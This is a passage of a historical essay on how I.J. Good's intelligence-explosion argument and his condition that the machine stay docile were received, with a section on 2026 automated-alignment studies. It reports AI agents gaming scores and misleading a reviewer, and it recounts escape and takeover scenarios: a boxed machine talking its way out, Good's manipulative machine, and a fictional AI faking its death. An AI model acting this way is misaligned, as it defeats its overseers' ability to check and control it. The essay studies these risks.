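This reply assumes that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goals. Chalmers traces that view to David Hume, who held that reason does not settle what anyone should value. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject its makers' values as irrational. That would make it harder to control, though it might also be morally better than they are. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. On Hume's view, an ultraintelligent machine could be docile, or it could want to destroy the planet.

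The reply is weaker for the machine Good expected, a neural network trained by reward and punishment. Chalmers points out that the makers of a learning machine control only its starting state, learning rule and training, and have no direct control over its final values. They would have to find out afterwards what motives they had produced. So although Vinge's comparison does not prove that docility is impossible, the reply offers no way to produce it.

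Vinge also doubted that locking up such a machine would make it safe to use. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to bring about their release.

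Good's condition requires the machine to tell people how to keep it under control, which it can't do if nobody talks to it. Chalmers concludes that any hope of complete confinement depends on people neither talking to the machine nor letting it learn about them, and that even then a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would. People therefore have to choose, at least in part, between isolating the machine and asking for its help. Chalmers still thinks isolation is worth trying with early systems, which are less able to escape and which people could study before trusting them with more.

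Vinge argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. Good reached a similar view in 1998. Vinge also recalled a suggestion of Good's that does not depend on control, the "Meta-Golden Rule". Vinge paraphrased it as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He found it wonderful, but said that most of his friends did not believe in it because it is so hard to state what anyone would gain by following it.

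### Machines that help to control machines

Good's condition requires the machine to be both willing and able to help people control it. Researchers can now test both on systems that fall short of ultraintelligence, in work they call alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examines whether the company's language models could help to align themselves, a question close to Good's.

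A larger test followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, power seeking and giving in to requests disguised to get round a model's safeguards. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model with it, and scored the result on three to five standard tests. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues do not cite Good or compare their work with his condition.

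The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if a method leaves even one test unimproved, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a further test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers picked for follow-up still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

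Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people on seven of the failures. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not see their results and try again, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. In a fairer test of the agents' judgement, some runs started from a human idea. Those runs did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

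One smaller experiment comes close to the charitable reading of Good's condition. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best, which used about 2,400 training examples, brought the stronger model's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. A weaker machine therefore made a stronger one behave much better, at least on the ten failures that the audit measured. But the two models were close in capability, at 156 and 158 on a general index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Good's machines would have to do this repeatedly and across much larger gaps in capability.

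The agents were mostly docile, but Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a method the researchers reported.

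Claude Opus 4.8 was also the reviewer that approved each method and the judge that confirmed the suspected cheating. The researchers therefore relied partly on the honesty of one copy of the model to check another, which is Good's circle on a small scale. The operating system also kept the hidden tests out of the agents' reach, and that protection works whether or not the model is honest. The researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

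They expect the approach to get harder. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour to test, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A series of machines that each keep the next one docile would need alignment to improve at least as fast as capability.

People already had tests for all ten failures. Much of the work on control has no such tests, and somebody has to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models make this judgment. They asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score again. From the results, they made 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers considered one clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked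 the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that human researchers would do so 77% of the time.

Guessing would score 50%, and each model's margin of error was about ten points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test has too few pairs (92) to rank the models reliably, but being good at other work does not seem to give a model this kind of judgement.

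The human judgments used as the standard were not very consistent either. Before their discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after talking, and reached 77% only for pairs with a clear difference in score. If a machine offered advice on how to keep it under control, experts might well disagree about whether the advice was good.

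## The view that the argument was ignored

Right after the sentence about the last invention, Good wrote in 1965 that it was "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". Consistent with this remark, all three of his references for the intelligence explosion were to his own work. He was describing the years before his paper, so the remark is not evidence of how people received it. But it makes a later silence easier to believe, because there was hardly any discussion of the idea when the paper appeared.

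The view that people ignored the argument requires that those best placed to respond, especially the people building AI programs, did not do so for decades after they could have read it. Some discussion of the argument would be consistent with this view.

### The appeal of 1970

In 1970, Good published an article on the social repercussions of computers in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which did not exist yet, and repeated his argument that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He also proposed "press-button peace", a scheme based on computerised cooperation between countries.

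In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good argued that it was not too early to consider the possibility of the machine, even if the chance of getting it soon was small, because the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad". He said his main reason for raising the matter was his hope that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and that somebody should start an association to consider it.

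Good's 1970 argument makes better use of a small probability than his 1965 case for funding the machine, which failed if the machine was as likely to do harm as good. In 1970 he was only asking people to think about the machine, which takes few resources and is worth doing whether the machine is likely to turn out well or badly.

He also gave readers a concrete scenario to discuss, in which the machine could get round people who were ready to cut off its power. It could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and advise that they be well paid. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The early steps require only advice that people might well accept.

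By 1970, readers had more to respond to than one paragraph in a long paper about the brain. Good had warned of a threat, set a deadline and proposed an association. There is no sign that anyone founded it by 1980. The organisations that most resemble it are the Singularity Institute, an independent group that ran workshops on the subject, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both were founded at least twenty years after Good's deadline.

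### What readers took from the article

People read at least one entry in the 1970 article. Good's list of computer generations included a British codebreaking machine from 1943 with about a thousand gas-filled tubes, which he described as classified. The machine was Colossus, and the entry gave the computer scientist Brian Randell his first breakthrough in trying to find out what Turing had done during the war, according to Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*. Randell said the entry was, as far as he knew, the first public revelation of Colossus.

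Randell quoted the entry at length in 1972, in *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers*. He had found two earlier mentions of the machine in print, both much less detailed. He and his correspondents went over Good's entry closely. Randell corrected the initials of the engineer Tommy Flowers. Donald Michie, who had worked at Bletchley Park and was by then a leading AI researcher at Edinburgh, pointed out that the fastest machines ran at 5,000 pulses a second, not the 100,000 Good had given.

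Randell's paper appeared in *Machine Intelligence*, a series for AI researchers, so its readers had a reference to Good's article two years after he published it. The reference accompanied a quotation about the past.

This is better evidence of neglect than silence alone. AI researchers could easily have missed an article in a new environmental journal, and its lack of influence would then show nothing about what they thought of the argument. Here, at least some of them had reason to look it up. The evidence is still not conclusive, because Michie may have seen only the lines that Randell quoted, and Randell was writing history, so he had no reason to bring up machines that did not exist.

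In 2012, researchers who had tracked down a later article by Good believed that an essay published that year, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, would be the first to cite it for its discussion of machine superintelligence. They found this odd because they considered the article the second substantial analysis of the subject, after his 1965 paper. Such a claim is hard to establish, and they did not publish a search to support it. But in 2013, Mark Ward's BBC article *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* still brought up Good's later article for its mention of the classified machine rather than its discussion of superintelligence.

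Michie also told Randell that Turing was already speculating about thinking machines during the war, and that this excited some of his younger associates, "although most regarded it as cranky". If AI researchers felt the same way about Good's argument in 1970, they would have dismissed it rather than failed to notice it.

At least one writer responded in the 1970s. In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that the survival of man "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant. The first half is the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper with "may" added, so Lukasiewicz had almost certainly read the paper or someone who quoted it. He added that a merely intelligent man was unlikely to be able to predict what such a device would do. Good, by contrast, wanted people to work out the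 implications in advance.

The passage from Lukasiewicz comes from lukeprog's timeline, which has seven entries from 1966 to 1993, two of them for Good. The timeline covers only new ideas, and lukeprog describes it as incomplete, so it can't show how often people discussed the old ones. It does suggest that for a long time Good was one of the few people adding to his own argument.

### The testimony of philosophers

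The most quoted statement of this view is from Chalmers, who wrote in 2010 that the singularity, by which he meant Good's intelligence explosion, had not been of great interest to philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, though one might expect it to be. Good was an eminent academic, he wrote, "but his article was largely unappreciated at the time". He added that later discussion had mostly taken place on internet forums, in popular media and books, and at the Singularity Institute's workshops.

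Chalmers himself returned to the argument because of an event outside the universities. The ideas had interested him since he was a student, but he began to think further about them when he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. He then wrote about the argument in an academic journal.

Chalmers listed some exceptions in a footnote. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written about the subject in 1988 and 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998 and 2003, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2005 and the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hofstadter had also organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. The dates of these exceptions still support Chalmers's view, because the earliest is 23 years after Good's paper and the others fall within about a decade of Chalmers's article.

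The footnote omits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whom Chalmers discusses elsewhere in the article. In 1985 Solomonoff published an argument for a speed explosion, in which machines design faster processors, run on them, and so finish each new design sooner than the last. Chalmers treats this as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, which may be why Solomonoff is not on the list. Even so, three years before the earliest listed exception, an AI researcher was writing about machines that speed up their own development.

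Other writers have since made the same judgement, though not independently. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that these ideas took "many decades" to spread from science fiction to popular science magazines and finally to serious philosophers. His article appeared in a collection of replies to Chalmers, who had thanked him for comments on the original paper. Uziel Awret, the collection's guest editor, reprinted Chalmers's paragraph on the neglect of Good in his *Introduction* (2012), along with the names in the footnote.

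Awret also qualified this, writing that mathematicians, AI researchers and futurists had discussed the idea but that it had until recently been less popular with philosophers. If he is right, Chalmers's complaint is more accurate about philosophy than about AI. None of the three gave figures.

### Counting the citations

Some figures do exist. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy, has a list of works that cite the 1965 paper. It contains fifty entries, dated as follows:

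| Years | Works listed |
|---|---|
| 1965–1999 | 1 |
| 2000–2009 | 4 |
| 2010–2011 | 3 |
| 2012 | 9 |
| 2013 onwards, including two marked "forthcoming" | 33 |

The only entry before 2000 is Good's own 1975 article in the journal *Synthese* on explicativity, corroboration and the relative odds of hypotheses. He had worked on this subject since Bletchley Park, so he probably cited the 1965 paper for its treatment of probability or information rather than for the intelligence explosion. Three of the four entries from the next decade are by Bostrom, starting with a 2002 article on the ways humanity might become extinct. The fourth is a book by John Stewart on the direction of evolution.

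For 35 years the list contains only work by Good, and for the next ten years it contains little except work by Bostrom. The jump in 2012 is due in large part to Chalmers's article. Four of that year's nine entries appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the article and was now publishing replies to it.

These numbers are not decisive, because the list is a poor record of the early years. It is an index for philosophers, so it would miss most of what psychologists, brain researchers and computer scientists wrote. It has no entry for Lukasiewicz in 1974 or for Vinge's 1993 essay, probably the most influential early use of Good's paragraph. Vinge thought that recognition of what was coming had spread through the sixties, seventies and eighties.

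The list also has smaller faults. One article on controlling an AI system that only answers questions appears twice, and papers on fossil rodents and genetic drift are included despite having no obvious connection to Good. The missing disciplines matter most, because anyone who cited Good's long treatment of cell assemblies in the 1960s or 1970s was probably studying the brain.

### Measuring delayed recognition

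In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) uses "Sleeping Beauty" for a paper with delayed recognition and "prince" for the later work that draws attention to it. Among philosophers, the obvious candidate for the prince of Good's paper is Chalmers's article, although Bostrom cited Good's paper eight years earlier.

Older definitions required a paper to pass thresholds that somebody had to choose, such as a minimum number of years with few citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced these with a single score, the beauty coefficient. They plot a paper's citations year by year and draw a straight line from the count in the year of publication to the count in the peak year. For each year they take the shortfall below the line and divide it by that year's count, or by 1 if the count is zero. The coefficient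 B is the total:

line(t) = c(0) + [c(peak) − c(0)] × t / t(peak)

B = sum, from t = 0 to the peak year, of [line(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t))

Here c(t) is the number of citations t years after publication. For an invented paper with yearly counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the line runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, so the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 0, and B is 20. A paper with counts of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 stays on the line and has a B of 0.

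Because of the division, early citations greatly reduce a paper's B. If the first invented paper had received two citations in each of the four middle years, its shortfalls would be 0, 2, 4 and 6. Each would then be halved, and B would fall from 20 to 6.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for more than 22 million papers. The highest score was 11,600, for a 1906 paper on adsorption whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete scored 2,258. Einstein's case shows that a great reputation does not prevent an academic's article from going unappreciated, a possibility that seemed to surprise Chalmers. Ke and colleagues suggest that a paper on a premature topic may fail to attract attention even when its authors are well established.

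They also found that scores vary continuously, with no gap between ordinary papers and Sleeping Beauties. Calculating the coefficient requires no thresholds, but *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that selecting papers with it still requires a cut-off. Whether the 1965 paper counts as a case of delayed recognition therefore depends partly on the cut-off chosen.

The PhilArchive counts are enough for a trial calculation of B. With 1965 as year 0 and a peak of nine citations in 2012, the line from year 0 to the peak rises by 9/47 of a citation a year. If there had been no citations before the peak year, B would be 207. The few citations listed for those years reduce it to about 195. In the data of Ke and colleagues, a score of 195 would put a paper in the top 1% but outside the top thousand.

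That comparison is weak because they used a far larger database, covering most of science. A fuller count would probably raise the peak, which would increase B, and add early citations, which would reduce it, possibly by a lot. If the paper really received two citations a year from 1966 to 1999, and the later counts stayed the same, B would fall from 195 to about 105.

A proper figure would require complete yearly citation counts from a database that covers psychology and computing as well as philosophy. The counts would have to combine references to "Good 1965" and "Good 1966". PhilArchive uses 1965, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which lists Good's paper first in its bibliography, uses 1966.

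They would also have to find out why each work cited the paper. A brain researcher's 1970 citation of Good on cell assemblies would lower the coefficient even if the researcher had never considered the intelligence explosion. People could have read the paper steadily for years while hardly anyone discussed the argument that later made it famous.

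## The view that the argument kept circulating

Luke Muehlhauser, who also wrote the 2016 study of old AI forecasts, compiled the timeline as lukeprog. He concluded from it that ideas about dangerous AI grew gradually over many decades as they passed from person to person, rather than coming all at once to "a Few Great Men". When a reader doubted that the timeline was worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that knowing how many people were involved can reduce "unwarranted hero worship".

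If he is right, the citation counts for Good's paper leave out much of the argument's history. Between 1966 and 1992 the idea appeared in novels, in *Playboy*, on television and in books by computer scientists. Most of the people who encountered it there would never have read *Advances in Computers*.

It matters, though, whether these writers borrowed only Good's word "ultraintelligent", repeated his reasoning without asking if it was sound, or examined it by looking for a weak step, testing it against evidence or carrying it further. People who call the argument neglected mostly mean that nobody examined it, so no number of magazine articles repeating it would prove them wrong.

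### Rival machines in 1966

Two works from 1966 resemble Good's writing but show no clear debt to it. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, a writer named Cade argued that building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort, so any country that built one would want its advice on national policy. Restricting the machine's information would make its advice worse, but leaders who didn't restrict it would in effect have handed over the country. A country led by such a machine would soon dominate the others unless they handed over control too. Cade expected the process to end with one authority ruling the whole Earth.

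Cade does not name Good there or use his vocabulary. Rivalry between countries drives the process Cade describes, which does not require a machine to design a better one and would work even if the machines never improved. In Good's 1962 chapter, the rival machines merge by agreement. Good did not adopt Cade's gloomier view of international competition until 1998.

Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, which shares its name with the codebreaking machine that was then still secret, also begins with an arms race between the two superpowers. According to lukeprog's summary, one of their computers then improves itself enough to take control of the planet. This is nearer to an intelligence explosion, but Jones could have got the idea without Good. Campbell had published a story in 1932 about machines creating their superiors, and Good himself had said that science fiction was where people made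 the point.

### Good in *2001* and in *Playboy*

Good's name reached a wide public through Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records that Kubrick consulted him about computers. The Chessprogramming wiki lists Minsky as another adviser and reports that the book by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke refers to both men. The film's computer, HAL 9000, is not docile and turns on its crew, but it does not design a successor or start an intelligence explosion, so the film spread Good's reputation more than his argument.

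Clarke presented the argument itself a few months later. In Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), he introduced Good as a scientist at Trinity College, Oxford, who had given the matter much thought. Good had moved to Virginia the year before, so Clarke probably relied on the paper's title page or earlier contact. Clarke used the word "ultraintelligent" throughout and quoted the sentence about the last invention. He also quoted Good's remark that building such a machine would be "playing with fire", and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals.

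Clarke changed the order of events. In Good's 1965 paragraph, a machine that already far surpasses everybody sets off the explosion, whereas Clarke starts with a machine that is merely intelligent. This leads to "a kind of chain reaction", because the machines will rapidly improve themselves, and the ultraintelligent machine appears after a very few generations, each perhaps only a few months long. Clarke's version is closer to Good's IBM lecture, where the machine that starts the explosion need only be good enough to design a better one.

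The change makes the argument depend much more on the explosion. If the gains from each generation shrank quickly, Good would still have his ultraintelligent machine, since he assumed it at the start, but Clarke might never get one. Clarke supports the chain reaction only by saying that the machines will improve themselves rapidly, which is the claim in question.

Clarke also ended his quotation before the docility condition, one of the two ideas whose omission Barrat complains about in the Gizmodo extract. Clarke paraphrased the other, the claim about survival, and explained it by saying that machines more intelligent than people could solve all their problems. After the quotation, he discussed the word "need". He wrote that necessity had driven people for most of history, and that the machine would force them to decide what they were living for.

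Clarke did raise the problem of control, but he took it from Minsky. In the lines Clarke quotes, Minsky saw no reason to expect machines to stop improving once they came close to human intelligence, and he left open whether people could keep some control of them, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke found that phrase ominous. He added that few if any studies of the social effects of computers had addressed the problem, which he thought understandable because the machines of the day were obviously not superior to people.

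The rest of the essay is about life afterwards. Clarke expected nearly everyone to be out of work and suggested that a world run by machines might need no more than a million people. He joked that the machines might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150. He then described people living beside machines much as the Amish live beside modern America, and saw no reason why this should not last for centuries. But the Amish depend on the tolerance of a more powerful society, and Clarke did not explain why the machines would be tolerant, a gap that Good's condition was meant to fill.

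### From 1974 to 1979

In 1974 Lukasiewicz echoed Good's opening sentence, including the words "early construction". Clarke's paraphrase does not contain those words, so Lukasiewicz must have seen the original sentence or somebody else's quotation of it, although he and Clarke both softened "depends" to "may depend". Lukasiewicz took the word "ultraintelligent" and the claim about survival from Good, but did not mention an explosion in that passage.

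Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) has no visible link to Good, but it bears on his condition that the machine be docile. In lukeprog's summary, a program that spreads from computer to computer finds ways to raise its own intelligence and begins protecting itself and gathering resources. It then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret before turning on people. Such a machine would pass a test of obedience as long as it suited it to do so. Good's 1970 machine also gets round its operators, but it does so by giving them advice and does not hide its existence.

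Christopher Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, probably brought Good's word "ultraintelligent" to its largest audience since Clarke. His book about the coming computer revolution, *The Mighty Micro* (1979), forecast electronic books, self-driving cars and, eventually, "ultra-intelligent machines" far more powerful than people. It became a six-part television series, according to The Independent's *Forgotten authors No.51*. Evans died before the series was finished, and the last programme, fourteen years after Good's paper, included four guests discussing the future. The blog Afflictor names Good as one of them.

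Evans also wondered whether superintelligent computers might find great intelligence unpleasant and decide to limit their own development, as Hillary reports in *In love with a computer*, a 1981 newspaper review. Good had answered that a machine that feared for its job could improve itself instead. That answer does not meet Evans's objection, because a machine that disliked being intelligent would not want to improve itself either. The objection is still weak, since a single machine that enjoyed its intelligence could carry on, and people might build a better machine whether or not the existing ones approved.

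Readers could easily miss all this among the forecasts about microchips. Reason's *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, a review of the American edition, covers arms spending, new electronics companies, trade unions and the chance that microprocessors would shrink the state, but does not mention ultra-intelligent machines.

### What the computer scientists wrote

Clarke and Evans wrote for the public, so their writing is limited evidence of what AI researchers thought of the argument. Donald Michie, Good's former colleague at Bletchley Park, is a better source.

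In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not say how many people had answered, and the question as he described it was not about how a takeover would happen. Even so, at least a large minority of those who answered took seriously an outcome that Good had been warning about since 1959.

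None of the article's 42 references is to Good, and the danger Michie described does not require an intelligence explosion. A working party had met at Lake Como in June 1972 to consider how large computer systems might develop. It expected that the networks running a city's electricity, traffic, police and banks would grow and merge through ordinary engineering, and that AI research would later give them the ability to plan and make decisions. People might then depend on systems that they could no longer fully understand or control. Michie listed some possible remedies, including audits of computer programs and programs that could understand other programs. The second remedy resembles Good's idea that a machine might help people to control it, but is less ambitious.

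Michie did discuss Good's machine by name eleven years later, in *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984). He and Johnston called Good and the MIT computer scientist Edward Fredkin "futurologists" who had speculated about an ultra-intelligent machine that would reprogram itself within hours and rapidly become hundreds of times smarter than people. They put this description in quotation marks without giving a source, and Good's 1965 paragraph contains no such timetable.

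They set the idea aside in favour of a danger they thought would come first, the "ultra-clever machine", a system that economic pressure has made so efficient that nobody can follow how it works. They illustrated it with chess. A program that searches ahead can list every position it considered, but there may be a million, far too many for a person to take in. A program that looks up its move in a huge stored table can give no reason for it. They called the range between these extremes the "human window", where a machine uses about as much calculation and memory as a person does and people can make sense of its reasoning. They wanted designers to keep machines inside this window, even if the machines performed less well.

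This argument is about priorities and does not dispute Good's conclusion. Michie and Johnston even seem to accept it later in the book. They mention Fredkin's forecast that a machine equal to human intelligence would take fifteen to forty years, and write that from there "it should not be too great a step" to Good's machine. They give no reason, although an intelligence explosion depends on whether that step is small.

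Their remedy also affects Good's argument in a way they did not discuss. They suggested that society might one day refuse to certify any computer that many people depended on if its methods were too complex to understand. A machine that stayed inside the human window could hardly surpass every person at every intellectual task, so a strict rule would keep ultraintelligent machines out of the most important jobs, though it would not stop somebody from building one.

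Fredkin proposed a world institute, perhaps in Geneva, where scientists could work towards an intelligent machine without political or commercial pressure. He pointed out that nobody had ever produced a complex program without bugs, and he found flaws in a "super-intelligence" frightening to consider. The institute would therefore also set standards to guard against them. Michie and Johnston reported that the new Turing Institute in Glasgow was dedicated to realising this idea. The Glasgow institute opened only a few years after the date by which Good had hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards. But Fredkin's main goal was to create the machine, whereas Good had asked for an association to consider it.

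Minsky's afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1984) is harder to classify. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) include it among earlier discussions of an intelligence explosion, while lukeprog's timeline puts it with works about machines whose rules have unintended consequences. Neither list connects it to Good. The online version carries a notice that it was considerably revised, so its exact wording is poor evidence of what readers saw in 1984.

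In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described the dangers that would make the machine necessary for survival, which Good's paper does not do. In lines that lukeprog quotes, Moravec admitted that intelligent machines threaten people's existence, but thought there was very little choice about building them if "our culture" was to last. He expected a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster sooner or later, and argued that a larger and more capable culture could cope with more of them. If it grew fast enough, it would have some chance of surviving forever.

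The reasoning behind "forever" can be made exact. Let r(t) be the chance that some disaster destroys the culture in century t, if it has survived until then. The chance that it lasts through n centuries is

S(n) = [1 − r(1)] × [1 − r(2)] × … × [1 − r(n)]

If the risk stays at 1% a century, S(n) falls to about 37% after a hundred centuries and eventually to almost nothing. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every century, the risks add up to less than 2%, so the culture has a better than 98% chance of never being destroyed. Moravec's case therefore requires growth to reduce the danger quickly, and by more than the machines add to it.

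Moravec also argues for the survival of a culture, which might go on without people in it, whereas Good had written about the survival of "man". Moravec does not name Good in these lines, and the threat he describes does not require an ultraintelligent machine, since he thought that machines only as clever as people would already have enormous advantages in competition.

### Mention and examination

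The works differ both in how they are connected to Good and in how they use his argument:

| Work | Connection to Good | Use of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cade (1966) | Resemblance only | Takeover through rivalry between countries |
| Jones, *Colossus* (1966) | Resemblance only | A story about a self-improving machine |
| *2001*, film and novel (1968) | Good advised Kubrick; the novel refers to him | None in the story of HAL |
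| Clarke, *The Mind of the Machine* (1968) | Names and quotes him | Repeats it without the docility condition |
| Lukasiewicz (1974) | Echoes his opening sentence | Claim about survival only |
| Ryan (1977) | Resemblance only | A story about a machine that hides its growth |
| Evans (1979) | Uses his word; Good appeared in the series | Asks whether the machines would choose to stop |
| Michie and Johnston (1984) | Name him twice | Set it aside for a nearer danger |
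| Moravec (1988) | Resemblance only | A reason for a claim like Good's about survival |

Those who say the argument was ignored can accept every row of the table and still reply that a mention in a popular book is not engagement by the field. Clarke's complaint about the lack of serious studies supports them, as does Muehlhauser and Salamon's list of earlier discussions. For 1966 to 1992, apart from Good's own articles and von Neumann's posthumous book, the list has only Minsky's afterword and Solomonoff's 1985 paper on machines that speed up their own development. Muehlhauser found few names for the period in which, by his own account, the ideas were spreading from person to person. He also wrote that he ended his timeline in 1993 because interest grew and new ideas came much faster after that.

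The reply is less convincing as a claim about who knew of the argument, and it is wrong if "ignored" means that AI researchers had never heard of the idea. Minsky and Michie were leaders of the field, and both knew who Good was independently of Clarke. By 1968 Minsky had said in public that machines would not stop at the human level, and by 1972 Michie had asked his colleagues about a machine takeover.

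It is much closer to the truth if it means that they did not examine the idea. Someone examining it might have asked how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long a successor would take to train. They might also have considered the objection, printed by Good's associate editor in 1962, that some problems would hold up even a very good artificial intelligence. None of the writers in the table examines the idea this way where he mentions or echoes Good. Evans came closest when he asked about machines that choose to stop, but he seems to have left the question open.

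Popular writing could lead to technical work in those years. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) introduced the idea of a program that copies itself across a network, and computer security specialists still use his word for it, "worm". Programmers could write a worm for the computers of the time, but nobody could build an ultraintelligent machine to see what it would design.

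## Why AI researchers left the argument alone, and whether they were right to

Michie and Minsky knew both Good and the idea, so ignorance can't fully explain why AI researchers didn't examine the argument. Chalmers suggested that its "highly speculative flavour" had put academics off. Other possible reasons are the form of Good's paper, the decline of neural networks, a shortage of money, the lack of anything to test, and a run of bad forecasts. These explanations imply that different people would have stayed silent at different times, so the history can rule some of them out.

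### The paper at Lake Como

If AI researchers ignored Good's argument only because they had missed one paragraph in a statistician's long paper about the brain, they should have responded once someone gave them the paper. Michie came close to testing this at a June 1972 meeting at Lake Como, which he organised. He chose the papers for discussion, including Good's. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives.

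Ten men spent five days there. Nine came from AI research or the computer industry, and the tenth was a bank director whom Michie invited as a lay member. Besides the incomprehensible systems that Michie later warned about, one participant, Cordell Green, listed cut-throat international competition and "political megalomaniacs" with intelligent machines as dangers in his notes. None of these dangers requires machines that design their own successors. The group concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and did not commit to further work.

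The paper's place on the reading list does not prove that anybody read it closely, and Powell suspects that Michie favoured work by friends and colleagues. Even so, these researchers had the paper, and the organiser of their meeting on the social effects of AI had been close to Good since the war. If they overlooked the intelligence explosion, difficulty in finding the paper does not explain why.

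John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, said at Lake Como that it was "too early to speculate". Powell calls this kind of claim disingenuous, because the participants speculated freely. Michie even had them fill in a survey on the first and last days about when machines would reach adult human intelligence and whether they might take over. But McCarthy could consistently have been willing to guess while thinking it was too early to act. He expected AI to help people understand the consequences of their policies much better than they did in 1972, which gave him a reason to wait. Good's docility condition also relies on help from the machine, though Good wanted people to discuss safeguards before it existed.

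### Money and neural networks

Powell also blames threats to funding. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report on AI to the British government's research funders, and it was especially critical of Michie's work. Michie had first described the meeting entirely in terms of threats to humanity. By the time it took place, with Lighthill's report on the way, the agenda also covered benefits, and the title no longer mentioned the researchers' "responsibility".

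This may explain why Michie changed how he presented the subject, but he did not drop it. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold further conferences in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, none of which took place. The bank director told him there seemed "rather little support" for the study among the others. Michie showed the most lasting interest of all the participants, even though his funding was under such direct attack. We would expect the opposite if money alone explained why researchers left the subject alone.

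A shortage of money probably doesn't explain researchers' silence, because few returned to the subject when the money came back. Muehlhauser quotes one history that calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for AI and another that describes an industry growing from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Yet he knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and none seemed to have much to do with the boom. Much of the money went to expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field such as configuring computer orders, and companies that wanted such programs had no reason to pay anyone to think about ultraintelligence.

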